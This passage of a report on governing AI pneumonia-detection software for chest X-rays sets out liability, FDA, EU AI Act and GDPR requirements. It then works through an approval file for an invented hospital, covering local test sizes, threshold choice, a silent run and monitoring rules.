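Studying the pneumonias that the software misses would take much longer. Doctors might be less careful when the software doesn't flag a film, and the share of patients with missed pneumonia who go untreated might rise from 30% to 40%. Detecting that rise would take about 355 missed pneumonias in each group, and the software misses only 50 a year at this hospital. One hospital would need 21 years, but about 20 hospitals of the same size could finish in one year. The study would need more cases and time than this, because the same doctors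 would treat many of the patients.

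## What accountability and the law require to be explained

Some patients will be harmed, and some will sue, long before trials of this size can finish. Courts and investigators will then want to know who made each decision and what information they had. They may need very different explanations from the ones tested in experiments with clinicians.

### Who may have to answer for a missed pneumonia

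Suppose one of the 50 patients the software misses each year at the hypothetical hospital arrives during a night shift with a cough and a mild fever. The model gives the chest X-ray a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50, so no flag appears. A junior doctor reads the X-ray as clear and sends the patient home. Three days later the patient is in intensive care with pneumonia, and a radiologist rechecking the first X-ray can see a faint patch.

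The patient could bring a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists, from a Romanian perspective, three conditions for a radiologist to be liable: harm to the patient, a clear causal link between the radiologist's work and the harm, and fault. Defects in medical equipment fall under separate rules. US malpractice law similarly requires the patient to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm.

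The doctor's best defence would be notes from that night recording the symptoms, what the doctor saw on the film, whether the software's result had arrived, and why pneumonia seemed unlikely. An account of how the network reached 0.41 would add little, because the doctor saw only that the software had not flagged the film. It would matter more whether anyone had told the doctor that the software misses one pneumonia in ten.

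The hospital would have to justify decisions it made months earlier. For example, the manufacturer might have supplied the software with a threshold of 0.40, which the hospital then raised to 0.50 to cut false alarms. The software would have flagged this film at the original setting. An investigator could see that from a log of the score, the threshold and the software version, but not from a heat map. The hospital might still be able to defend the higher threshold if it had written down its reasons, its local test results and its arrangements for reading unflagged films.

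The manufacturer would need to show what it claimed for the product, how it tested those claims and which weaknesses it disclosed. Its position would be weak if it had found in its own tests that the model often misses faint patches on films from portable machines, but had left this out of the instructions.

The network's opacity matters most when a court has to decide what caused an error. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* says that opacity makes it harder to tell whether the fault lies with the physician who relied on the software or with developers who didn't test it properly. The EU has responded by changing the rules of proof in its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively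 difficult to prove, a patient who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption that it exists. The manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption, and good test records would help.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for harmful AI results. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

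### How AI advice changes judgments of blame

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers have used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other. Some participants read that no AI was involved, others that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and others that the AI had found it.

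In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The missing flag might therefore slightly help the night-shift doctor's defense, while a doctor who overruled a correct flag would be more likely to lose than one who had worked without software.

Telling participants the AI's error rates changed these judgments. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, disclosing the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, lowered support for the patient from a half to a third. At the invented hospital, the software leaves 8,125 films unflagged and 50 of those patients have pneumonia, so the rate is about 0.6%. For a doctor who overruled a flag, the more useful figure would be the share of flags that are false, which is 76%. Michael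 Bernstein, who led the experiment, said that once people knew the AI makes mistakes, they had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected how mock jurors judged a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

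A hospital that wanted this protection would have to save the radiologist's first reading, and its time, before the AI's flag appeared. The same record would show whether the software had led the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If a hospital keeps those but not the first reading, a court will see the AI's correct flag but not the evidence that the doctor had looked independently.

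These judgments were about short invented cases, but jurors in a real trial would hear experts from both sides. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did on the night shift. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American findings might not apply in the many countries where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide whether a doctor was at fault.

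Doctors' fear of blame can affect patients before anyone makes a legal claim. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in both experiments, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and extra tests. If doctors at the invented hospital acted on every flag to protect themselves, 1,425 people a year without pneumonia would receive tests or treatment they didn't need. This fear may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes an NHS project that used AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Liability was the radiologists' main legal worry beforehand, but they soon became comfortable overriding the software.

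### Why image software can't explain its way out of US device law

In one area, US law makes explanation a condition of escaping regulation. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on that exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these tests, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, go through one by one:

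1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about care or offers recommendations.
4. It gives the professional enough of the basis for a recommendation that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

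A pneumonia model that reads X-rays fails the image test, and it would still be a device even if it came with a perfect heat map, a written reason for every flag or fully readable weights. The concept bottleneck model described earlier adds up scores for named findings, but it would also fail because a network derives those scores from the X-ray. If a radiologist typed in the findings and the software only added up the scores, it would pass the image test, but the other three tests would still apply.

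The January 2026 guidance relaxed the other tests more than this one. Under the earlier version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining tests. It treats some risk scores the same way, including one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts heart problems within 24 hours still needs FDA review.

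The guidance also calls for less detail under the explanation test. A developer can summarise its general approach, put the information most relevant to the decision first, and offer the rest on request. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2022 version was almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. The FDA also now considers automation bias under this test. A professional is less likely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently when the software is more automated or the decision is more urgent, since an urgent case leaves little time to study even a good explanation.

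The exemption therefore requires explanations from software that the FDA doesn't review. When the FDA does review software, such as a pneumonia model, it relies mainly on evidence about the product.

### What the FDA expects manufacturers to disclose

The US regulation for triage software also requires the manufacturer to give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, along with the test protocols and results. The test set has to include enough patients from important groups, and enough images from different kinds of equipment, to estimate performance for each.

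The hospital receives part of this in the labelling, a term that covers the instructions and other documents supplied with a device. For triage software, the labelling has to cover:

- the patients and users the product is meant for, and the training those users need
- compatible imaging equipment and the requirements for input images
- situations in which the software may fail or perform below its usual level
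- a detailed summary of the tests, with confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups

A board can learn a great deal from this information, such as whether the manufacturer tested the model on films from portable machines, though none of it explains an individual flag. The board can also compare the labelling with the summary that the FDA usually publishes when it clears a product.

In two non-binding documents, the FDA has encouraged manufacturers to go further. Principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 describe transparency as communicating a product's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Draft guidance from January 2025 suggests summarising an AI device in a model card, a short standard description of what a model is for, how developers built it and how well it works.

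### Looking for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not it uses AI and whether or not the FDA has cleared it. Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with this part of the regulation.

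Under that regulation, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The duty lasts as long as the hospital uses the tool.

This wording suits a risk calculator with a box for the patient's race better than an X-ray model, whose only input may be brightness values. A manufacturer could truthfully say that race and sex aren't among the model's inputs. But Achara and colleagues' audit showed that networks can infer sex from a chest X-ray, and the general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are. A hospital would be unwise to rely on the list of inputs alone, and would learn much more from error rates for each patient group.

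### The federal model card and its repeal

For a short time, federal rules also required a standard description of some predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take full part in Medicare's payment programmes. Healthcare Dive reported that a rule ONC finalised in December 2023 required developers to let certain users see a tool's intended use, known risks, and how the developer maintained it.

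The duty started in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how developers validated it, how well it performed and how they would monitor it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. People commonly called these the "AI model card" requirements.

The federal model card requirements applied to predictive tools supplied as part of certified health record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A sepsis warning system built into the patient record would be a typical example. A pneumonia model that a hospital buys separately and connects to its image archive would normally not have been covered, so the board reviewing it could not count on receiving a model card.

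On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirements. It cited a lack of evidence that they were clinically useful and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

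ONC went ahead with removing the model card requirement, though it dropped more than half of the other removals it had proposed. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes developers' duties to support source attributes, give users access to them and manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still have obligations under contracts, FDA rules and laws against discrimination.

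ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users hadn't engaged with the information. That would be a good objection to an explanation meant for the bedside, but it is a weaker one to a model card, because doctors rarely have to decide whether the training data suited the hospital. Review boards and purchasing departments make that decision, and a model card that a few of their members read carefully could affect thousands of patients.

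Hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal would leave them to vet AI on their own, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital that wants the information will have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) recommends that hospitals review their licence and service agreements, since many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts. A large hospital group may obtain the same 31 items through negotiation, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

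### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU is slowly adding duties while the US removes them. The EU's AI Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers most such devices, including diagnostic imaging software. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow only the existing device law, but the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept them under the AI Act as well. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start of their high-risk duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

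The date could matter to a board deciding now, because the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when its duties for them take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have a separate deadline. A December 2025 proposal to revise the device law would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

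Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the input data the system needs and the arrangements for human oversight.

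The same article requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any technical features that help explain the output. A manufacturer whose product draws heat maps would have to describe them, but the wording doesn't clearly oblige a manufacturer without such a feature to add one. No court has settled whether a bare flag is interpretable enough. Someone could argue that it isn't, but a manufacturer could reply that the threshold, the calibration results and the error rates allow a doctor to interpret it.

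Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, though experiments with clinicians suggest that awareness alone won't prevent it.

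A radiologist who reads every film can easily reverse a flag. Software that clears normal films without a human reading them is much harder to justify under this article, because nobody can reverse a result they never look at. Its manufacturer would have to argue that checking samples and being able to switch the software off provide enough oversight for the risk.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. A hospital has to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It has to monitor the system, report serious problems, and make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It also has to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A patient may sue years after an X-ray, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months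 could lose the record of the score and threshold for that X-ray.

### Whether patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but only if the system is listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Medical devices are high-risk through a different annex, so a patient whose pneumonia the model missed doesn't have this right just because the model is a medical device.

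Emergency departments may be an exception, because Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that decides which patients a doctor sees first would belong there. The classification is less clear for software that moves a flagged X-ray up the radiologists' queue. It sorts films rather than patients, but in a crowded department a late reading can delay treatment. A manufacturer that sells its product for this purpose should get legal advice on whether Annex III applies. The answer also affects the starting date, which is 2 December 2027 for systems on that list.

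Even where the right applies, the patient can ask the hospital only for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision. A doctor could probably satisfy the article without any account of pixels or weights, by saying that the software hadn't flagged the film, that the film had looked clear, and that the patient's oxygen level had been normal.

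The Act's duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III. So does the duty of some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. For most medical devices, these matters are covered by other laws, such as national rules on patients' rights and the EU's data protection law.

### Data protection when a doctor makes the decision

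The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If a doctor reads the film, examines the patient and then decides on treatment, the decision isn't solely automated and this right normally doesn't apply. But a doctor's name on the report may not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it to accept or refuse customers. A hospital where doctors approved every result without looking at the film could face a similar argument. The doctor needs the time and authority to disagree with the model, and records of how often doctors disagree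 would be useful evidence.

Clearing normal films automatically is more likely to fall under Article 22, at least if the result determines whether a patient goes home. Because the films are health data, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice in the public interest and, in either case, safeguards for the patient.

In 2025, in another case about credit, the Court explained that to give meaningful information, an organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. This is easy to do for a salary or a missed payment but much harder for an X-ray, where the hospital would have to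 say something like "the software would have flagged a denser patch in this area" and have grounds for believing it.

When a doctor makes the decision, the hospital still has other duties, but none requires it to give a reason for each score. Patients can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would include a stored score or flag, and the hospital has to tell them why it uses that data and who receives it. The hospital will usually also need to write a data protection impact assessment before using the software, because it processes health data on a large scale.

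### Reasons, documents and people

The table sets out what each body of law calls for when a hospital uses pneumonia software.

| Law | Reasons in each case | Documents about the system | A person able to overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice and product liability | The clinician's own reasons | Test results, warnings, settings and logs | No general rule, but it affects who is at fault |
| FDA rules for triage devices | No | Yes | Yes, ordinary reading continues for every film |
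| US ban on discrimination | No | Evidence of efforts to find and reduce bias | No specific rule |
| US model card duty, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes, if the tool comes with certified record software | No |
| AI Act duties for medical devices, from 2 August 2028 | No clear duty | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act right to an explanation | Yes, but only for Annex III systems | No | No |
| GDPR, when a doctor decides | No, but the patient can obtain the stored result | Usually an impact assessment | Yes, or the decision may count as automated |
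| GDPR, when software decides alone | Yes, on request | Usually an impact assessment | Yes |

Reasons for an individual decision matter most in two situations. In a malpractice case, the clinician has to explain why they followed or overruled the software, and a heat map can't do that. When software decides alone, the GDPR gives the patient a claim to an explanation of how it used their data, so an explanation method could become legally necessary. A board that lets the software clear films that no clinician has read would have to find a method that explains unflagged films, but most products explain only the films they flag.

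## What an approval file should contain: a worked example

Before approving anything, a review board needs most of the documents that a court might later request. The approval file contains these documents and a record of the board's reasons for its decision. Several professional and accrediting bodies have published guidance on what a hospital should establish before approval.

### What professional bodies ask for

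In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets minimum standards, with chest X-ray software as its main example. A hospital should begin with a clinical problem and check that the maker's official statement of intended purpose matches it. It should confirm the claimed accuracy and adopt the product only if the clinical benefit is large enough to justify it. Staff should record how the service performs before the software is introduced, including how long patients wait for a report, so they can tell later whether it improved. Hospitals in England must also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what the hospital will do about each.

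The closest US equivalent is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI includes health systems, patient groups, universities and technology companies. The guidance tells hospitals to ask a vendor how it tested the product, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the product on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It then tells hospitals to check a product more often the closer it is to decisions about patients.

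Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance isn't a condition of accreditation, though courts might use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care. They also doubt that many small hospitals can follow it. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked its accuracy on their own data and only 44% had checked it for bias.

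Palmieri and colleagues also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. Hospitals rely on state agencies to license doctors, and a central body could evaluate AI products in a similar way. That would work well for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as where the training films came from. Accuracy varies between hospitals, so each would still need a local test.

In May 2026, CHAI (2026) followed the guidance with playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment, vendor contracts and staff training. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Its assessors may look, for example, for written rules on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

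Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate covers the hospital's procedures and does not validate individual products. A certified hospital could still buy a poor pneumonia model, and a vendor can't use its customers' certificates as evidence that its model works.

### What committees have to work with

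Real committees often decide with much less evidence than this guidance calls for. One UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that procurement rules gave staff no real way to test each product on local data, so they could only ask vendors for written evidence and score it. Several people said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods, and some found it hard to decide how long a trial should last.

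Monitoring was weaker still. Some committees left it to the clinician who had wanted the product, who has a reason to hope it succeeds. Another interviewee said the initial approval takes so much work that later checks become an afterthought. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire models in practice. A board can avoid some of these problems by deciding, before approval, how long the trial will last, who will monitor the product and what the rule for stopping will be.

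### The file for the invented hospital

The invented hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have pneumonia. The vendor claims that its model has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The table shows what the hospital's board would ask for.

| Question | Evidence | Who supplies it | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the product for? | Regulator's clearance and instructions for use | Vendor | The hospital's planned use falls outside the stated purpose |
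| Which films did it learn from? | Hospitals, machines and patient ages, and how developers decided which films showed pneumonia | Vendor | The vendor won't say, or nobody checked the labels |
| How accurate is it here? | A test on consecutive local films | Hospital's imaging scientists and a panel of specialists | It catches fewer than 121 of 139 pneumonias, or flags over 20% of patients without pneumonia |
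| Which patients does it serve less well? | Error rates by age, sex, race and type of machine, with the number of cases in each group | Vendor and hospital | Sensitivity is clearly lower in one group and there is no plan to protect those patients |
| When does it fail? | Known failures, examples of missed films, and reports from other hospitals | Vendor and its customers | It fails on a kind of film that is common here, and staff can't work around the problem |
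| What do clinicians see, and how does it affect their decisions? | A study of clinicians with and without the explanation, with right and wrong flags counted separately | Vendor, then a smaller hospital study | The software will advise doctors on diagnosis and no such study exists, or the explanation led doctors to accept more wrong flags |
| Who is responsible for it? | A named clinician, a deputy, and a list of people who may switch it off | Hospital management | Nobody accepts the role, or the only person checking the product is the one who requested it |

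Any one of these grounds is enough for the board to refuse approval. If the board added up scores instead, a low price could make up for missing evidence about older patients.

Vendors rarely share their training images, so the board usually has to rely on a description of them. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) presents a tool that rates a product as high risk on this point if the vendor shares nothing about its data, and as medium risk if it shares some details. If a vendor refuses to provide even a summary, the board cannot judge whether the model was trained on images from patients like the hospital's.

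What belongs in the row about clinicians' decisions depends on how the hospital will use the software. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made doctors more trusting without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. A vendor's demonstration of its heat maps therefore isn't enough for software that advises on diagnosis. For software that only reorders the reading queue, the board could approve a flag with no explanation.

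### How many films the local test needs

The size of the test depends on the expected sensitivity, p, and on the margin of error the board will accept:

cases = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0025, or 138.3, so the test needs 139 patients with pneumonia. At 5% prevalence, the hospital would have to collect about 2,780 consecutive films to find them, which would take about 15 weeks. The same films would include 2,641 patients without pneumonia, enough to estimate a specificity of 85% to within 1.4 points.

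The season affects how long this takes. If only 3% of patients had pneumonia in summer, the hospital would need about 4,630 films to reach 139 cases. The test should therefore end when it has enough cases rather than on a fixed date.

Even if the true sensitivity were 90%, a test with a 5-point margin would have less than a 50% chance of producing a confidence interval entirely above 85%, which is needed to show that sensitivity exceeds that figure. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 363 pneumonia cases, or nearly nine months of films.

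The invented board plans to let radiologists read every film, so it accepts a lower standard and requires the whole interval to lie above 80%. To meet that standard, the model must catch at least 121 of the 139 pneumonias. A model with 90% sensitivity would pass about nine times in ten.

Testing subgroups takes far more films. Suppose 30% of the pneumonias appear on films from portable machines. The test would then include about 42 of these cases, and the margin for that group would be 9 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 139 pneumonias on portable films, or about 9,270 consecutive films and 11 months of testing. For a group with 10% of the pneumonias, the same margin would take nearly three years. If sensitivity were 90% in one group and 80% in another, the hospital would need about 200 pneumonias in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

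The hospital can save time by adding stored films of patients already known to have had pneumonia. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends supplementing a local test with selected positive and negative cases. Such films can improve the estimate of sensitivity in a small group, but they may make the model look better than it is, because cases that everyone missed won't be labelled as pneumonia in the archive. They also can't show how many films the model will flag on a normal day.

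The panel also has to decide which patients in the test really had pneumonia. It should check all of the roughly 521 flagged films, a random sample of the 2,259 unflagged ones, and every unflagged film from a patient who later had a CT scan, received antibiotics or returned to hospital with a chest infection. With a random sample alone, the estimate of sensitivity would be too imprecise. A sample of 500 would be expected to contain just three missed pneumonias, each standing for four or five in the full set, and the estimate could range from about 76% to 98%.

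### Choosing a local threshold

The hospital should choose its threshold on one set of films and test it on another. If it used the same films for both, the threshold would tend to suit those patients by chance, and the test would overstate later performance. The hospital should also ask the vendor whether the product's clearance allows the threshold to be changed, since some products give only a yes or no at a fixed setting.

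Suppose the hospital runs the software on stored films from 200 patients with pneumonia and 2,000 without. The table scales the results to one year at the hospital. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

| Threshold | Pneumonias flagged | Missed | False flags | Flags per day | Extra false flags per extra pneumonia found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 415 | 85 | 855 | 3.5 | – |
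| 0.50 | 450 | 50 | 1,425 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 470 | 30 | 2,280 | 7.5 | 43 |
| 0.30 | 485 | 15 | 3,800 | 11.7 | 101 |

The board has to say how many false flags it would accept to find one more pneumonia. When the software only changes the reading order, a false flag does little harm, because a radiologist would have read that film anyway. If the board accepts up to 20, it should choose a threshold of 0.50. If the software advised on diagnosis, a false flag would do more harm because it might lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics, so the same hospital could reasonably choose a higher threshold.

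### Running the software silently

The Royal College recommends a silent run, like the five-site NHS trial described earlier, before a product goes live. Because the software processes real films as they arrive, including blurred and mislabelled ones, a silent run shows more about everyday performance than a test on a curated archive. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, notes that a silent run can also reveal changes in calibration without affecting care.

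*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes another silent run of chest X-ray software in the NHS. Because the results had no effect on patients, local governance teams could approve the project as a service evaluation. The hospital then used the findings to choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

The panel will sometimes find a pneumonia that both the doctor and the radiologist missed, perhaps weeks after the patient went home. The hospital needs to decide in advance how quickly the panel will review films and who will contact the patient. If the panel waited until the end of the run, it could discover a harmful mistake too late to help the patient.

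At the invented hospital, the silent run includes 2,780 patients and uses the threshold of 0.50. The software flags 125 of the 139 patients with pneumonia and 396 of the 2,641 without it, so it passes both accuracy tests. But it does worse on films from portable machines, where it catches 33 of 42 pneumonias (79%), compared with 92 of 97 (95%) on films from fixed machines. The confidence interval for portable machines runs from 64% to 88%, and a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

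Under the board's rules, this is a ground for refusal unless the hospital has a plan to protect these patients. The radiologists propose to read every portable film early, whether or not the software flags it. This is practical because the hospital takes only about 1,500 portable films a year, or four a day. About 32 of the 50 pneumonias the software would miss each year would be on portable films, which would no longer wait behind the flagged ones.

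A silent run can't show how doctors will react to the flags, because no doctor sees them. CHAI recommends a small pilot between the silent run and full use. The invented hospital could run the pilot with a few radiologists for a month and check whether unflagged patients wait longer than before.

### Three decisions from one file

The vendor's clearance covers prioritising films in a queue. The hospital's managers also want to use the software as a second reader and, eventually, to clear films without a human reading them. The board should vote on each use separately.

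The board can approve the software for prioritising films, as long as radiologists read all portable films early. The software matches its stated purpose and passed the local test, and a missed pneumonia leads to a delay that the hospital can measure and limit. CHAI's risk tool gives software that supports workflow a low risk rating for its distance from the patient. The tool's rating for human review is harder to apply, because software that reorders a queue acts before anyone checks its output. The radiologist's later reading protects the patient only if it comes soon enough, so the board should set a maximum wait for unflagged films.

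The file doesn't yet support using the software for second reading. The silent run measured only the software's accuracy, so the board has no evidence of how the hospital's doctors would respond to wrong flags. The product's clearance doesn't cover this use either. The American College of Radiology advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless a practice has made an informed decision to use it outside its stated purpose. The board could postpone its decision and ask for a product cleared for this use and a study that records each doctor's diagnosis before and after the flag appears.

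**Clearing films unread.** The board should refuse this use. In the silent run, 14 of the 2,259 patients whose films the model left unflagged had pneumonia, or about one in 160. Even at a threshold of 0.30, the figure would be about one in 380. If the board wanted no more than one missed pneumonia per 1,000 cleared films, the hospital would need about 3,000 cleared films with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the model met that limit.

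The test also covered only pneumonia. A film without pneumonia may show a tumour, a collapsed lung or a misplaced tube, and the file does not show how often the software would leave such films unflagged. The Royal College expects trained staff to validate AI findings, as the product's licence requires.

Clearing films would also make the software harder to monitor. As long as radiologists read every film, their reports reveal many of the software's misses. If they read only a random tenth of the cleared films, they would find about five missed pneumonias a year, too few to detect a moderate decline in the software's performance.

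### Conditions for approval

Everyone who will see the flags should have training before the software goes live. The Royal College recommends balancing examples of impressive finds with examples of misses and false alarms, and telling users the expected error rates.

The Royal College also wants users to interpret the film before they look at the AI result, and suggests requiring an extra click to display the result. This is harder with prioritising software, because a film's place at the top of the queue already reveals the result. The hospital could place some unflagged films near the top so that position alone doesn't reveal a flag. The portable films would partly do this anyway.

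Radiologists should be able to overrule a flag without asking permission or writing a justification. The American College of Radiology recommends logging when users accept, reject or overrule the software's results. Radiologists should also have a separate button for reporting faults, such as a result attached to the wrong patient. The named clinician would review these reports and send them to the vendor. The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to share safety events confidentially with an independent organisation so that others can learn from them.

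For routine monitoring, the hospital can compare the software's results with radiologists' reports. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, describes a method from the radiologist Nina Kottler, who works for an imaging technology company. A language model extracts the findings from each report and compares them with the AI's results. Radiologists then check a sample of the cases where the two agree and a sample of those where they don't. The cases where they agree need checking too, because the software and the radiologist may have missed the same pneumonia.

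The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry that lets hospitals compare their results with national figures, but the uses it lists include collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, not pneumonia. The invented hospital will have to set its own limits. Its rules for pausing the software could be:

- The weekly number of flags falls below 18 or rises above 54. The hospital expects about 36, and chance alone would rarely push the number outside this range. Staff would adjust the limits for winter and summer.
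- The software misses 20 or more pneumonias in a quarter. With about 125 cases a quarter, a model that still had 90% sensitivity would do this only about 2% of the time. One whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would do so about 89% of the time.
- The software attaches a result to the wrong patient, or a patient comes to serious harm and its result may have contributed.
- The software stops producing results and staff can't tell which films it has processed.

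Because the weekly count doesn't require a diagnosis, it can reveal a sudden problem within days, such as a new X-ray machine that disrupts the model's output. It can't show whether the flags are right, so the hospital also needs the slower quarterly check. The radiologist on duty should have authority to switch the software off, including at night, and staff should practise returning to the ordinary queue. After a pause, only the board should be able to restart it.

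An update suspends the approval until the hospital has tested the new version. The quickest test is to run it on the 2,780 films from the silent run, whose diagnoses the panel has already established, and review every film where the old and new versions give different results. The hospital shouldn't give those films to the vendor for training, because the new version could then do well on them without being better on new patients. The hospital should also add recent films each year so that the test reflects changes in patients and machines. If the update passes, users need further training on what has changed.

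### The explanation the board receives

Most board members won't read the whole file. The imaging scientists should put a paragraph like this on the first page, and clinicians who use the software should receive the same text:

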